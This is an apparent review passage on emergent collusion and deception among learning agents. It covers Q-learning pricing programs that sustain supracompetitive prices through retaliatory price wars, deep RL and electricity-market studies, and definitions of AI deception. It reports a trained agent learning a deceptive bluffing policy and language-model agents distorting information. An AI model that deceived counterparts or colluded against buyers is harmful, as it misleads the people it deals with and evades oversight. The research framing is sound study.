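# Emergent collusion and deception among learning agents in markets and games

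## What counts as collusion and deception when the agents are learning programs?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two programs that repeatedly set prices for competing products, each adjusting its prices only in response to the profits it earned. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to exchange messages. After long practice, they typically charged well above the competitive price, and on average they captured about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly over both products would have brought.

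A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to the rewards it receives, such as profit in a market or a win in a game. Behaviour is emergent if it arose from the pursuit of another objective and nobody rewarded it, demonstrated it for the task or asked for it. Researchers have looked for emergent collusion and deception in simple pricing programs, in programs that play games and, more recently, in language models, which produce text and can act as sellers or players once somebody describes the task to them in words. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran simulated markets and workflows with such models in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. They reported sellers that kept prices up together and agents that withheld or distorted information their partners needed.

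Among people, collusion suggests an agreement and deception suggests an intention. A pricing program that consists of a table of numbers has neither in any obvious sense. Economists and computer scientists have mostly avoided this problem by looking at what an agent does and what it would do if circumstances changed, which an experimenter can test.

### Repeated games and the two benchmark prices

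In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on what the others do. In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation repeatedly and can respond to what happened earlier. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road are playing a repeated game if each posts a price every morning and can see the other's price.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a single round of pricing, the equilibrium price is called the Nash price, and it is the usual benchmark for competition. The Nash price can be well above cost. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, even competing sellers charge about 47% above cost, because their products differ somewhat and a seller that raises its price loses only some of its customers. The monopoly price, which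 maximises the sellers' joint profit, has roughly twice that markup in the same market. Harrington (2019) writes in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* that competing firms "leave money on the table". They would all earn more if they all charged more, but each would lose by raising its price alone.

Economists call any price above the Nash level supracompetitive, whatever its cause. To say how far above competition a group of sellers has got, Calvano and colleagues use a profit index:

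profit index = (average profit − Nash profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The profit index is 0 when sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn what they would under monopoly. If competition yields 6 per seller and monopoly 10, sellers who average 9.4 score 0.85. A price index works the same way with prices in place of profits, but the two can differ. Profit hardly changes with price near the monopoly level, so sellers can charge somewhat less than the monopoly price and still score near 1 on profit.

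A small positive score may not indicate collusion. The programs in this experiment could choose among only 15 prices, which might not include the exact Nash price. Two sellers that settled on the nearest available price above it would score about 0.12 without cooperating, and two that settled just below it would score about −0.02. A score of 0.85 is well outside that range.

### Why high prices alone are not collusion

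On Harrington's definition, firms collude when they sustain a high price through strategies that reward a firm for keeping to that price and punish it for departing from it. High prices can also arise without collusion. Suppose that sellers persuade a government to impose a minimum price above the competitive level. Buyers pay more, but no seller keeps its price high because it fears punishment or hopes for reward from the others.

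Learning programs can also arrive at high prices without collusion in a less familiar way, by learning badly. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which programs chose how much to produce and ended up producing less than the Nash quantity, which keeps prices high. Some of those programs had no memory of past actions, so they could not punish a rival for what it did last period. Some gave no weight to the future, so punishment could not deter them. Yet these programs restricted output even more than the others did. Most likely they had failed to learn that selling more would raise their profits.

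Calvano and colleagues argue that the difference between collusion and a failure to learn matters, even though the buyer pays the same either way, because a firm would soon drop a program that was grossly failing to maximise its profit, whereas sellers have no reason to abandon a high price backed by punishment. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Harrington imagines two managers who each adopt a learning program they do not understand, see profits rise, and keep it. If both programs have merely failed to discover undercutting, the managers still see profits rise, and neither has an obvious reason to drop the program. That would change when a third firm or a better program discovered undercutting.

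A numerical example shows what a punishment has to achieve. Two sellers in a cartel both hold the high price and earn 10 each per period, compared with 6 each in competition. A seller that undercuts while the other still holds the high price earns 14, but for only one period, because the other seller then returns to the competitive price for good. Economists call this rule the grim trigger.

Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, the weight δ (between 0 and 1) that a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Profit two periods ahead counts δ², three periods ahead δ³, and so on. The comparison is then:

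- Keeping to the cartel is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, which adds up to 10 ÷ (1 − δ).
- Cheating is worth 14 now and 6 in every later period, which adds up to 14 + 6δ ÷ (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that the cartel holds if 10 is at least 14 − 8δ, which means δ must be at least (14 − 10) ÷ (14 − 6) = 0.5. The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from cheating, and the bottom is the gap between the profit from cheating and the profit once the cartel has collapsed. A seller with δ = 0.8 values loyalty at 50 and cheating at 38, so it stays loyal. With δ = 0.3, loyalty is worth about 14.3 and cheating about 16.6, so it cheats. The same calculation for the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues gives a threshold of about 0.4.

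Harrington adds that the penalty must be credible as well as severe, meaning that the sellers must find it in their own interest to carry it out. A return to the Nash price is credible almost by definition, since no seller can do better by charging a different price while the others charge the Nash price.

The punishment need not last forever. In a price war, both sellers charge low prices for a while after one undercuts the other, then return to the high price. In the example, cheating gains 4 once, and each later period of competitive pricing costs the cheater 4. A one-period war is therefore never enough, because the loss comes later and counts for less than the gain. Two periods suffice if δ is at least about 0.62, and three if it is at least about 0.54. A shorter war can work if it is harsher. One period in which both sellers earn nothing would deter cheating if δ is at least 0.4, provided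 that both sellers could be relied on to carry it out.

Tit-for-tat is a more forgiving rule than the grim trigger. A player cooperates in the first round (for a seller, by charging a high price) and then copies the other player's previous move. If one of two tit-for-tat sellers undercuts by mistake, the other copies the cut in the next period, just as the first returns to the high price, and the two then take turns undercutting each other indefinitely. With grim triggers, the same mistake ends the cartel outright. Both problems are serious for learning programs, which try random prices during training and so are certain to make such mistakes. Calvano and colleagues give this as the reason their programs never settled on a grim trigger.

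Collusion is explicit if sellers reach it by communicating and tacit if they reach it without communicating. Communication may help sellers settle on a price, but it doesn't make undercutting less profitable. Even an explicit cartel therefore has to enforce its own agreement, since it can't expect a court to uphold it. The distinction matters a good deal legally because courts look for an agreement and usually for evidence of communication.

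Harrington also holds that collusion involves a mutual understanding among the firms that all are following such a strategy. The idea of a strategy is less awkward to apply to software than the idea of a mutual understanding. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, a program's strategy is a list of the price it will charge after each of the 225 possible pairs of prices in the previous period. The experimenters can read the whole list, which nobody can do with a human manager. They can also run a deviation test, in which they force one program to cut its price and see whether the other responds in a way that makes the cut unprofitable.

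### Learning by reward, and why other learners are a moving target

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. Nobody shows the program a correct answer. The reward can come long after the action that earned it, so the program needs a way to connect the two.

Q-learning, the method in the opening example, does this with a table. Each row is a situation, here the pair of prices that the sellers charged last period, and each column is an action, here one of the 15 prices the program could charge next. That makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run value of taking that action in that situation. After every period the program revises the one cell it has just used:

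new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the situation reached next)

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience overwrites old. Suppose α is 0.15, as in the main experiment, and δ is 0.9, a value chosen for illustration. If a cell stands at 100, the program earns 10, and the best cell in the next row stands at 95, then the new experience is worth 10 + 0.9 × 95 = 95.5. The cell moves 15% of the way toward that value, to about 99.3.

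The last term in the formula could let a program learn to avoid punishment without having any concept of it. Suppose a rival answers every undercut with a price war. Profits are then poor in the situation just after an undercut, so the estimates in that row fall. The next time the program undercuts, the update carries part of that low value back into the cell for undercutting. After enough repetitions, the estimate for holding the high price is larger than the estimate for undercutting.

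A program that always picked the action that looked best would never learn about the others, so it also has to explore. In the experiment, it picked a random price with a probability that began at 1 and shrank towards zero, and otherwise picked the price with the highest estimate.

Q-learning provably finds the best strategy for a single program in a stable environment if it explores enough. The proof does not cover several programs learning at once. For example, while one seller is still pricing more or less at random early in training, a second seller learns what each of its own prices earns against a random rival. Once the first seller settles down, those estimates are out of date. The second seller relearns and changes its prices, which makes the first seller's estimates out of date, and the cycle continues. Each program's exploration also adds noise to what the other is trying to learn.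 Chelărescu (2021) explains in *Deception in Social Learning*, a review of research on reinforcement learning with several agents, that the present situation is no longer enough to predict what happens next, because the other agents' private learning also affects it. Methods built for one learner may still work, but they have no guarantees and sometimes fail altogether.

Nobody could know in advance that the pricing programs would settle on any strategy, let alone a sensible one, so Calvano and colleagues had to check afterwards. They counted a session as finished once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions met this criterion, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods.

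Self-play is training in which an agent's opponents are copies of itself. It suits games such as chess and Go, where opponents at the right level are otherwise hard to find. Here too, the best strategy keeps changing, because the opponent soon gains every improvement the agent makes and knows the tricks it has learned. The two pricing programs differ slightly. They use the same learning method, but each keeps its own table and learns from its own profits. In games with too many situations for a table, researchers usually train a neural network to estimate the values or to choose the actions directly.

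### Deception without assuming a mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A householder can deceive a thief without words by packing a bag to make the thief think the house will be empty. A speaker can also deceive with a true statement, chosen because the listener will draw a false conclusion from it.

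Applied to a program, the definition runs into "intentionally" and "believing". Ward and co-authors proposed to keep both words and to define them by behaviour, using structural causal games, which are diagrams of a game in which arrows show what affects what. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definitions:

- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false.
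- An agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would have been content with some other course of action had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.
- One agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the first agent does not believe it.

One example is a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat. The opponent sees the choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only against a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

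In equilibrium the defender always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak defender gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating and being attacked. Holding off is the opponent's best response to a defence, because the defender is strong nine times out of ten. When the defender is weak, all three conditions of deception hold. The opponent has a false belief, because it acts as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak. The defender intends the opponent to hold off, because it would retreat and get 3 points if it were certain not to be attacked. The defender also does not act on any belief that it is strong. Sahbane and colleagues trained an agent on this game with no safeguards, and it learned exactly this policy.

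How much such a definition still depends on intention is debatable. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classes it as functional, because an observer can apply it without access to the agent's internal states. The paper then drops any separate test of intention and calls an algorithm deceptive if it leads someone to act as though a falsehood were true while not itself operating as though the falsehood were true.

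Other functional definitions replace the deceiver's intention with the deceiver's benefit. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as signals from an AI system that lead a receiver to a false belief, and then to an action that benefits the system, regardless of the system's internal processes. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, cite an older and narrower definition from Bond and Robinson (1988), false communication that benefits the communicator. Read strictly, it would exclude statements that are true but misleading.

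Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines a message or action as deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. He defines a lie as a statement that is false by the accepted meaning of its words. A price cut or a troop movement has no accepted meaning, so it can deceive but cannot be a lie.

The definitions differ on three test cases. The first is a bluff, such as a large bet on a weak poker hand. In the second, an agent passes on false information that it believes is true. In the third, a seller's program has data showing that a machine is faulty but leaves the fault out of the listing.

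| Definition | Bluff | Honest error | Concealed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) | Deception, if it works | Not deception | Deception only if the buyer ends up with a false belief, and not just ignorant |
| Ward and co-authors, as restated by Sahbane and colleagues | Deception, if it works | Not deception | Deception if the seller means to win the sale by it and the buyer acts as if the machine were sound |
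| Functional (*AI Deception*) | Deception, if it works | Deception, if the error happens to pay | Unclear, since silence may not be a signal |
| Sobel | Deception | Cannot arise in the basic model, where the sender knows the truth | Deception, if a fuller message was available |

Economists disagree about whether bluffing is deception. Experienced poker players know that opponents bluff and allow for it, so one can argue that nobody is fooled, because each player has the right odds in mind. Sobel answers that a player can have the right odds overall and still come away from a particular hand further from the truth than necessary. Large bets usually do mean good hands, so a rational opponent will sometimes fold to a bluff. The war game has the same structure. Sobel's view seems more useful for learning agents, which may well train against each other until neither holds any systematic error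 about the other. If deception required a systematic error, agents that had both become good at deception would no longer count as deceiving each other.

Whether concealing a fact counts as deception depends largely on what counts as a belief. For people, the philosophers' distinction between ignorance and error is clear enough, since not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking that it is Riga. The distinction is less clear when belief is defined by behaviour. Under that definition, a buyer's program with no data on faults counts as believing that the machine is sound if it pays the full price and would have walked away had it detected the fault, but not if it reduces the price it pays to cover unknown faults.

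Functional definitions are weakest when applied to honest errors. A seller's program that misreads its stock records, tells a buyer that only one item is left and gets a better price as a result meets every condition in the survey's definition. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, extends the objection with a machine that tosses two coins, one to decide whether to trade on inside information and one to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it. Its record then looks like deceit, although the two tosses were independent.

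From here on, deception means behaviour that gives another agent a false belief and benefits the deceiver. This definition is functional and the coin-tossing machine could satisfy it, so a single misleading act is weak evidence of anything, and repeated trials are better. For the insider-trading case, Shkolnikov suggests comparing how often an agent denies a trade that took place, which protects the gains, with how often it confesses to a trade that never happened, which protects nothing. The coin-tossing machine produces both falsehoods equally often. If an agent's false denials are much more common than its false confessions, it probably makes them partly because misleading others benefits it.

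## How do pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without communicating?

### The simulated market

The market that Calvano and colleagues simulated has two sellers, each with one product that costs 1 per unit to supply. Buyers choose between the two products and buying nothing. Their choices follow logit demand, a standard formula in economics. Seller 1's sales are

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1]

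where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, 2 is the quality of each product, and the final 1 stands for buying nothing. The constant μ, here 0.25, measures how different the products are. With a smaller μ, buyers switch more readily to the cheaper one. The Nash price works out at about 1.47, which earns each seller 0.223 per period, and the monopoly price at about 1.92, which earns each 0.337.

The 15 possible prices were evenly spaced from 1.43 to 1.97, a range that extends slightly past both benchmarks. The two programs set their prices at the same time, had a memory of one period and were not given the demand formula.

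In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the discount factor δ was 0.95. The probability of picking a random price in period t was e^(−βt), with β = 0.000004, so it fell to 67% after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million. Each program visited each cell of its table about 20 times through random exploration alone. The tables started with the values that would be correct against a rival that always priced at random. The experimenters ran 1,000 sessions for every combination of settings.

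### How a price cut comes to look bad

In standard notation, the rule that revises the table is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

where s is the pair of prices from the last period, a is the price that the program charges now, π is the profit it earns, and s′ is the new pair of prices.

Suppose that both sellers have been charging 1.78, the shared price at which sessions most often settled. Each earns 0.323 per period. Earning that forever is worth 0.323 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 6.46, so suppose the cell for charging 1.78 again holds 6.46. A seller that cuts its price to 1.58 for one period earns 0.355 in that period. If both sellers went straight back to 1.78 afterwards, the cut would be worth 0.355 + 0.95 × 6.46 = 6.49. If the cell for the cut held that value, the program would choose to cut.

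Now suppose that the rival has begun to answer cuts with cuts of its own. The program charges 1.58, earns 0.355 and arrives in the row for the prices 1.58 and 1.78. Earlier price wars have pulled the best value in that row down to, say, 6.20. The update is:

0.85 × 6.49 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.45

The cell for cutting the price now has a lower value than the cell for holding it, although the cut earned more in the period when it happened. From here on, the program charges 1.78 unless it is exploring. The figure of 6.20 is illustrative, but it implies that a cut reduces discounted profit by about 3%, close to what the experimenters measured.

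The rival's reaction must also be profitable, or the rival would unlearn it. A seller that stays at 1.78 while the other charges 1.55 earns 0.199, but it would earn 0.254 by also charging 1.55. So once one program tends to price low in the period after a cut, the other earns more in that period by pricing low too. This can happen without either program planning to punish the other, since each only has to adjust its table to what the other does.

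### Where the programs settled

The average profit index of 0.85 depended little on the choice of settings. When Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, the index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. At the midpoint of the α and β ranges, a session took an average of 850,000 periods to settle.

Both sellers ended up charging the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In 37% the prices were constant but unequal, and in the rest they cycled, mostly between two values. The outcome was an exact Nash equilibrium of the repeated game in about half of the sessions. Across all sessions, sellers lost an average of 0.2% by not playing their best reply, so the programs were not grossly failing to maximise profit, at least once training had ended.

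The theory of repeated games predicts that collusion will disappear when sellers care too little about the future, and it largely did. The index fell steadily as the experimenters lowered the discount factor, reaching 0.16 at δ = 0.35, close to the 0.12 that the price grid alone can produce. Below that discount factor the index rose slightly, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect this happened because a lower discount factor also makes new information displace old information faster. Programs with no memory likewise scored only a little more than the grid explains. The earlier programs of Waltman and Kaymak had shown the opposite pattern, which is good evidence that the two experiments found different things.

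Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew. The index fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Some of that decline occurs because the programs have more to learn with the same amount of exploration, as the table grows from 3,375 cells to about 50,000 and then to more than 750,000. With more exploration, three sellers reached about 0.75. People also seem to find it harder to collude in larger groups. In older laboratory experiments, tacit collusion was frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost absent with four, though in some recent experiments groups of three or four people colluded about as successfully as the programs.

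Other complications reduced the index without bringing it near zero. It was 0.76 when one seller's cost was half the other's, 0.70 when demand varied strongly at random, and 0.70 with 100 prices to choose from. It fell most, to below 0.60, when a seller entered and left the market at random. In that case retaliation was mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

### The forced price cut

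For their deviation test, Calvano and colleagues waited until a session had settled, then forced one program to charge the price that would maximize its immediate profit for a single period. From the next period on, both programs followed their learned strategies.

On average, the other program cut its price in the next period, and both then raised their prices back to their old levels, usually within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the time, the program that was forced to cut its price first ended up worse off overall.

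In sessions that had settled at 1.78, the rival responded to a forced cut by lowering its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the cut was large or small. The program that had been forced to cut also moved to near that level. It raised its price by 9% after a cut to 1.43, and lowered it by a further 11% after a cut to only 1.74. The last price it had observed from its rival was still 1.78, so its learned strategy already allowed for the coming price war. The episode reduced its discounted profit by 3% to 4%.

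The most telling evidence is that after the smallest price cuts, prices fell from 1.74 to about 1.55 before rising towards 1.78. If the two programs had simply drifted back to the price they had settled on, prices would have risen immediately. Across the 10,000 combinations of settings, harsher price cuts in response also went with higher profits (correlation 0.76). Both findings fit punishment well, although critics attribute the high prices to the way the programs learn.

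The price war was milder than it could have been, since 1.54 is still above the Nash price. In 92% of sessions, the trained algorithms returned to their long-run prices from every one of the 225 possible pairs of starting prices. In one session that the researchers mapped completely, the return took 6 periods on average and never more than 18.

### Sellers that take turns

Real sellers seldom change their prices at exactly the same moment. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had two Q-learning programs set prices in turn. Each price lasted two periods, so the rival could respond before it changed. The products were identical, and all buyers went to the cheaper seller. Total demand at price p was 1 − p, and supply cost nothing. Each program chose from seven prices spaced evenly from 0 to 1.

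A program in this market needs no memory of past prices, because the rival's current price is still in force and affects its profit directly. Its table has only 49 cells. The update differs slightly from the usual one, since it has to count two periods of profit before the program's next move:

profit now + δ × profit next period + δ² × best value at the next move

Klein also used a stricter benchmark than pricing at cost. When competing sellers take turns setting prices, they can undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price and the cycle starts again. Each seller earns a profit of about 0.061 per period in this cycle, compared with 0.125 under monopoly.

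After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached a collusive equilibrium, in which profits were above this benchmark and neither seller could do better by changing its strategy alone. In 241 of them, the sellers charged the monopoly price. When Klein forced one seller to cut its price in those 241 runs, prices spiraled downward, and the seller that made the cut lost more than it had gained. Prices then jumped back to the monopoly level in one move. The average price across runs appears to rise gradually only because the jumps came at different times.

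With 25 prices instead of seven, the programs almost never reached an equilibrium. Most runs ended in the repeating cycle of small price cuts and sudden jumps, and the same seller always made the costly jump while the other benefited. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, but the seller that kept resetting the price could have earned more with another strategy. A high average price in these runs is therefore weaker evidence of collusion than in the runs with seven prices.

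### Sellers that cannot see each other

A seller that cannot observe its rivals faces a harder problem, because a low price may come from a rival's cheating or from weak demand. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) tests programs on this problem in a market where two firms choose how much to produce. The market price is a demand level, either 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus the firms' total output. Each firm produces 100 in competition and 75 under full collusion. Each program observes only the last market price.

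If both firms produce 80 and demand is low, the price is 290 − 160 = 130. If demand is high and one firm raises its output to 100, the price is 310 − 180 = 130 as well. The other firm cannot tell which has happened.

The profit index was still 0.76. To find out how much the lack of information mattered, the researchers compared four versions of the market:

| What the programs observe | Fixed demand | Varying demand |
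|---|---|---|
| Both firms' past outputs | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Past market price only | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Varying demand lowers the index by about 0.04 when firms can see each other's output and by about 0.13 when they cannot. The difference, about 0.09, is the researchers' estimate of how much hidden output lowers the colluding firms' index. With larger swings in demand, from 250 to 350, the index was 0.72 for programs that could not see each other's output and 0.84 for those that could.

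Because the programs stored only one past price, they could not count the periods of a price war and stop after a fixed number. On average, they learned a response that ends by itself. After a low price, each firm expands its output, but moderately enough that the next price is higher than the last. The firms respond to the higher price with a smaller expansion, and the war gradually ends. Weak demand sets off the same wars even if nobody has cheated. These wars reduce profits, but if firms ignored every low price, any one of them could cheat freely while its rivals blamed weak demand.

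### Neural networks in place of tables

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which uses what it learns about one pair of prices to adjust its estimates for similar pairs. Such programs can learn much faster. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared several of them with ordinary Q-learning:

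- A deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network as its table.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probability of each price directly, in small steps.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns both values and probabilities and earns a bonus for varied behaviour.

Pairs of identical programs played 50 runs in each of three markets. The table shows the share of runs in which both sellers ended at the competitive price. In the remaining runs, the sellers settled above that price or got stuck at clearly different prices.

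| Program | Identical products | Identical products, limited capacity | Logit demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DQN | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| PPO, 15 prices | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| PPO, any price in the range | 46% | 0% | 76% |
| SAC | 0% | 0% | 12% |

Deng and colleagues used a low threshold for collusion and widely spaced prices, which made the deep learning programs look more collusive than they were. A run counted as collusive if its average price index exceeded 0.05. Sellers chose from 15 prices between 0 and 1, so two sellers of identical products who each charged one step above cost would score 0.14, even though neither could gain by changing its price. In the logit market, 62% of runs with DQN sellers counted as collusive, although these sellers' average price index was close to zero.

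The other problem is that the study uses zero, the cost of supply, as the competitive price in the market with limited capacity, where each seller can supply at most 0.6 units. If one seller charges zero and sells its 0.6 units, the other can charge 0.2, sell 0.2 units to the remaining buyers and earn 0.04. Charging zero is therefore not an equilibrium, so the column of zeros in the table provides little evidence about collusion.

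*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025), a later study by the same researchers, gives clearer evidence of competition. It again used the logit market, with 20 runs for each kind of program. PPO sellers kept close to the Nash price, as DQN sellers mostly did, while prices under table-based Q-learning were higher and more varied. Pairing a DQN seller with a PPO seller made high prices even less likely. Deep learning programs also quickly earned more than Q-learning programs that had already finished training.

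In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), sellers using the deep learning algorithms DQN and PPO charged prices above the competitive level without being instructed to, although other work has found deep learning more competitive.

### Electricity and congested services

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) used deep learning programs to simulate four power generators that repeatedly bid to supply a small network. Each generator observed its own output and profit and the electricity price at every point of the network, but not its rivals' bids. The researchers trained the programs for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 settings, which differed in demand, the differences in generators' costs, and whether power lines had limited capacity.

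Prices exceeded costs by much more when the lines had limited capacity. A generator behind a congested line faces little competition and can charge more without colluding, so the researchers tested for collusion in the three settings that looked most suspicious by making one generator bid aggressively for its own immediate profit. In both low-demand settings, some or all of the rivals lowered their bids, which hurt the deviating generator, and later returned to their old bids. In the medium-demand setting, the rivals did not respond this way, and the researchers attribute the high prices there to the structure of the network.

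They also retrained the programs with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. The retaliation disappeared, but bids did not fall consistently, so even in the two settings that fit collusion, much of the high price probably came from the limited power lines. The results also call for caution because the component that evaluated the programs' bids during training could use joint information about the market, which separate companies would not normally share.

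*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (Zai and Berry, 2026) studies firms that share a limited resource, as cloud computing providers might. Customers dislike both high prices and crowding. Two DQN sellers chose prices from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.10, and both 0.05 and 0.15 were Nash prices. The sellers settled at 0.15 when exploration declined slowly and near 0.35 when it declined faster. Sellers with no memory always settled at 0.15, while those with longer memories sometimes priced higher but stayed well below the monopoly benchmark. Three sellers with slowly declining exploration settled at 0.05, the only Nash price in that case.

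The effect of memory is consistent with collusion, since only a seller that remembers can retaliate against a price cut. The effect of exploration is harder to interpret. More exploration tended to raise profits in the experiment of Calvano and colleagues, but Zai and Berry found that less exploration raised prices. Sellers that stop exploring early may never discover that undercutting is profitable. Zai and Berry do not report forcing a seller to cut its price, a test that would distinguish collusion from this failure to learn.

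### How long the learning takes

The main practical objection is that the programs learn far too slowly. Learning for 850,000 periods would take about eight years if sellers changed their prices every five minutes, and more than 2,300 years if they changed them once a day. Costs, products and competitors would change many times before the programs settled.

*Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, the first 100 periods carry more than 99% of the total weight, so profits after hundreds of thousands of periods have almost no weight. That setting is arguably too low for a real firm, which would give profit five minutes from now almost the same weight as profit today. But Klein found that learning broke down when the discount factor was very close to 1, so a programmer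 cannot simply enter the firm's true value.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise well before the programs settle, although the gain is modest at first, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation before using them. To test whether such training would carry over, they gave trained programs new partners. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each pair had developed its own way of coordinating, but it recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Where rivals' output was hidden, Calzolari and colleagues saw a smaller fall, from about 0.75 to 0.40, and a recovery to more than 0.60 within a few thousand periods. Training in advance would therefore shorten the process considerably, though the programs would still need some time together in the real market.

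In financial markets a period may last a fraction of a second, so millions of periods can pass within weeks. But the simulations do not model financial markets, where traders usually have less power over prices than the two simulated sellers.

According to *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Hettich (2021) tested sellers using deep Q-networks in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues and found that they could reach collusive prices sooner than table-based programs. Deng and colleagues also gave their deep learning programs only a tenth as many periods as their table-based ones, but in their logit market the deep learning programs priced closer to the competitive level.

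## Are the high prices enforced, or a by-product of how the algorithms learn?

Calvano and colleagues interpreted the price wars in their deviation tests as punishment, and economists have debated that interpretation since. Critics have described several ways learning programs can reach high prices without any threat, and some have found that the response to a price cut looks less like punishment on closer examination. Participants in this debate call collusion genuine if the prospect of retaliation keeps prices high, and spurious if the programs are merely missing a chance to earn more.

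### How learning alone can keep prices high

The simplest explanation is that the programs stop experimenting too soon. In Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, a seller that charges 1.58 earns about 0.35 per period when its rival charges 1.78, but only 0.21 when its rival charges 1.47. A program might try 1.58 a few times early in training, while its rival happens to be pricing low, and then stop experimenting, so its estimate of the profit from that price stays low. If both sellers later drift up to 1.78 and earn 0.32 each, the program will not go back to 1.58, even though it would now earn more at that price.

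*Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute the high prices of Q-learning programs to imperfect exploration of this kind, not to sophistication. It also proves that sellers' prices can lock in above the competitive level once experimentation ends, and gives a minimum probability that this happens. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2022) reported that more sophisticated algorithms moved towards competitive prices, the opposite of what one would expect if high prices depended on sophistication.

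Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) point to what the programs learn from as a source of the high prices. A standard Q-learning program revises only its estimate for the price it actually charged, so charging 1.78 for a period teaches it nothing about what 1.58 would have earned. With synchronous updating, the program calculates what every possible price would have earned against the rival's actual price and revises all its estimates together. This change brought prices down to the competitive level for sellers that cared only about current profit. However, the program needs some knowledge of demand to do the calculation.

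Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, studied sellers that set prices with the upper confidence bound algorithm, which does not experiment at random. It picks the price with the highest sum of estimated profit and a bonus that grows the longer a price goes untried. Two sellers with similar records tend to try the same price at about the same time, so each mostly sees what a price earns when the rival charges about the same. High prices therefore look better than low ones, and neither seller gathers much evidence about undercutting. Random swings in demand should weaken the effect, because they make the two sellers' records diverge.

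Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, showed that programs can become linked even when they experiment independently and at random. In their game, two players each have 2 dollars and decide whether to put the money into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and split equally. With g = 1.8, each player ends up with 3.60 dollars if both contribute and 2 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player ends up with 1.80 and the other with 3.80. Whatever the other player does, each ends up with more by holding back, just as a seller gains by undercutting.

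The players are Q-learning programs that act at random 10% of the time. They have no memory of past play, so they cannot retaliate. They nevertheless cooperate for long stretches, in a repeating cycle:

1. While both contribute, each program holds back about one period in twenty, by chance, and gets 3.80. Its estimate for holding back slowly rises.
2. When that estimate overtakes the one for contributing, the program starts to hold back most of the time. The other soon does the same, and both get 2.
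3. The estimate for holding back now falls quickly, because the program updates it in almost every period. The estimate for contributing hardly moves, because the program rarely contributes, so it still reflects the time when the other player was contributing too.
4. Contributing looks better again, and both programs return to it.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They analysed a smoothed version of the process in which both programs start with the same estimates, and found that coupling is impossible if the programs act at random at least this often:

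1 − √((2 − g) ÷ g)

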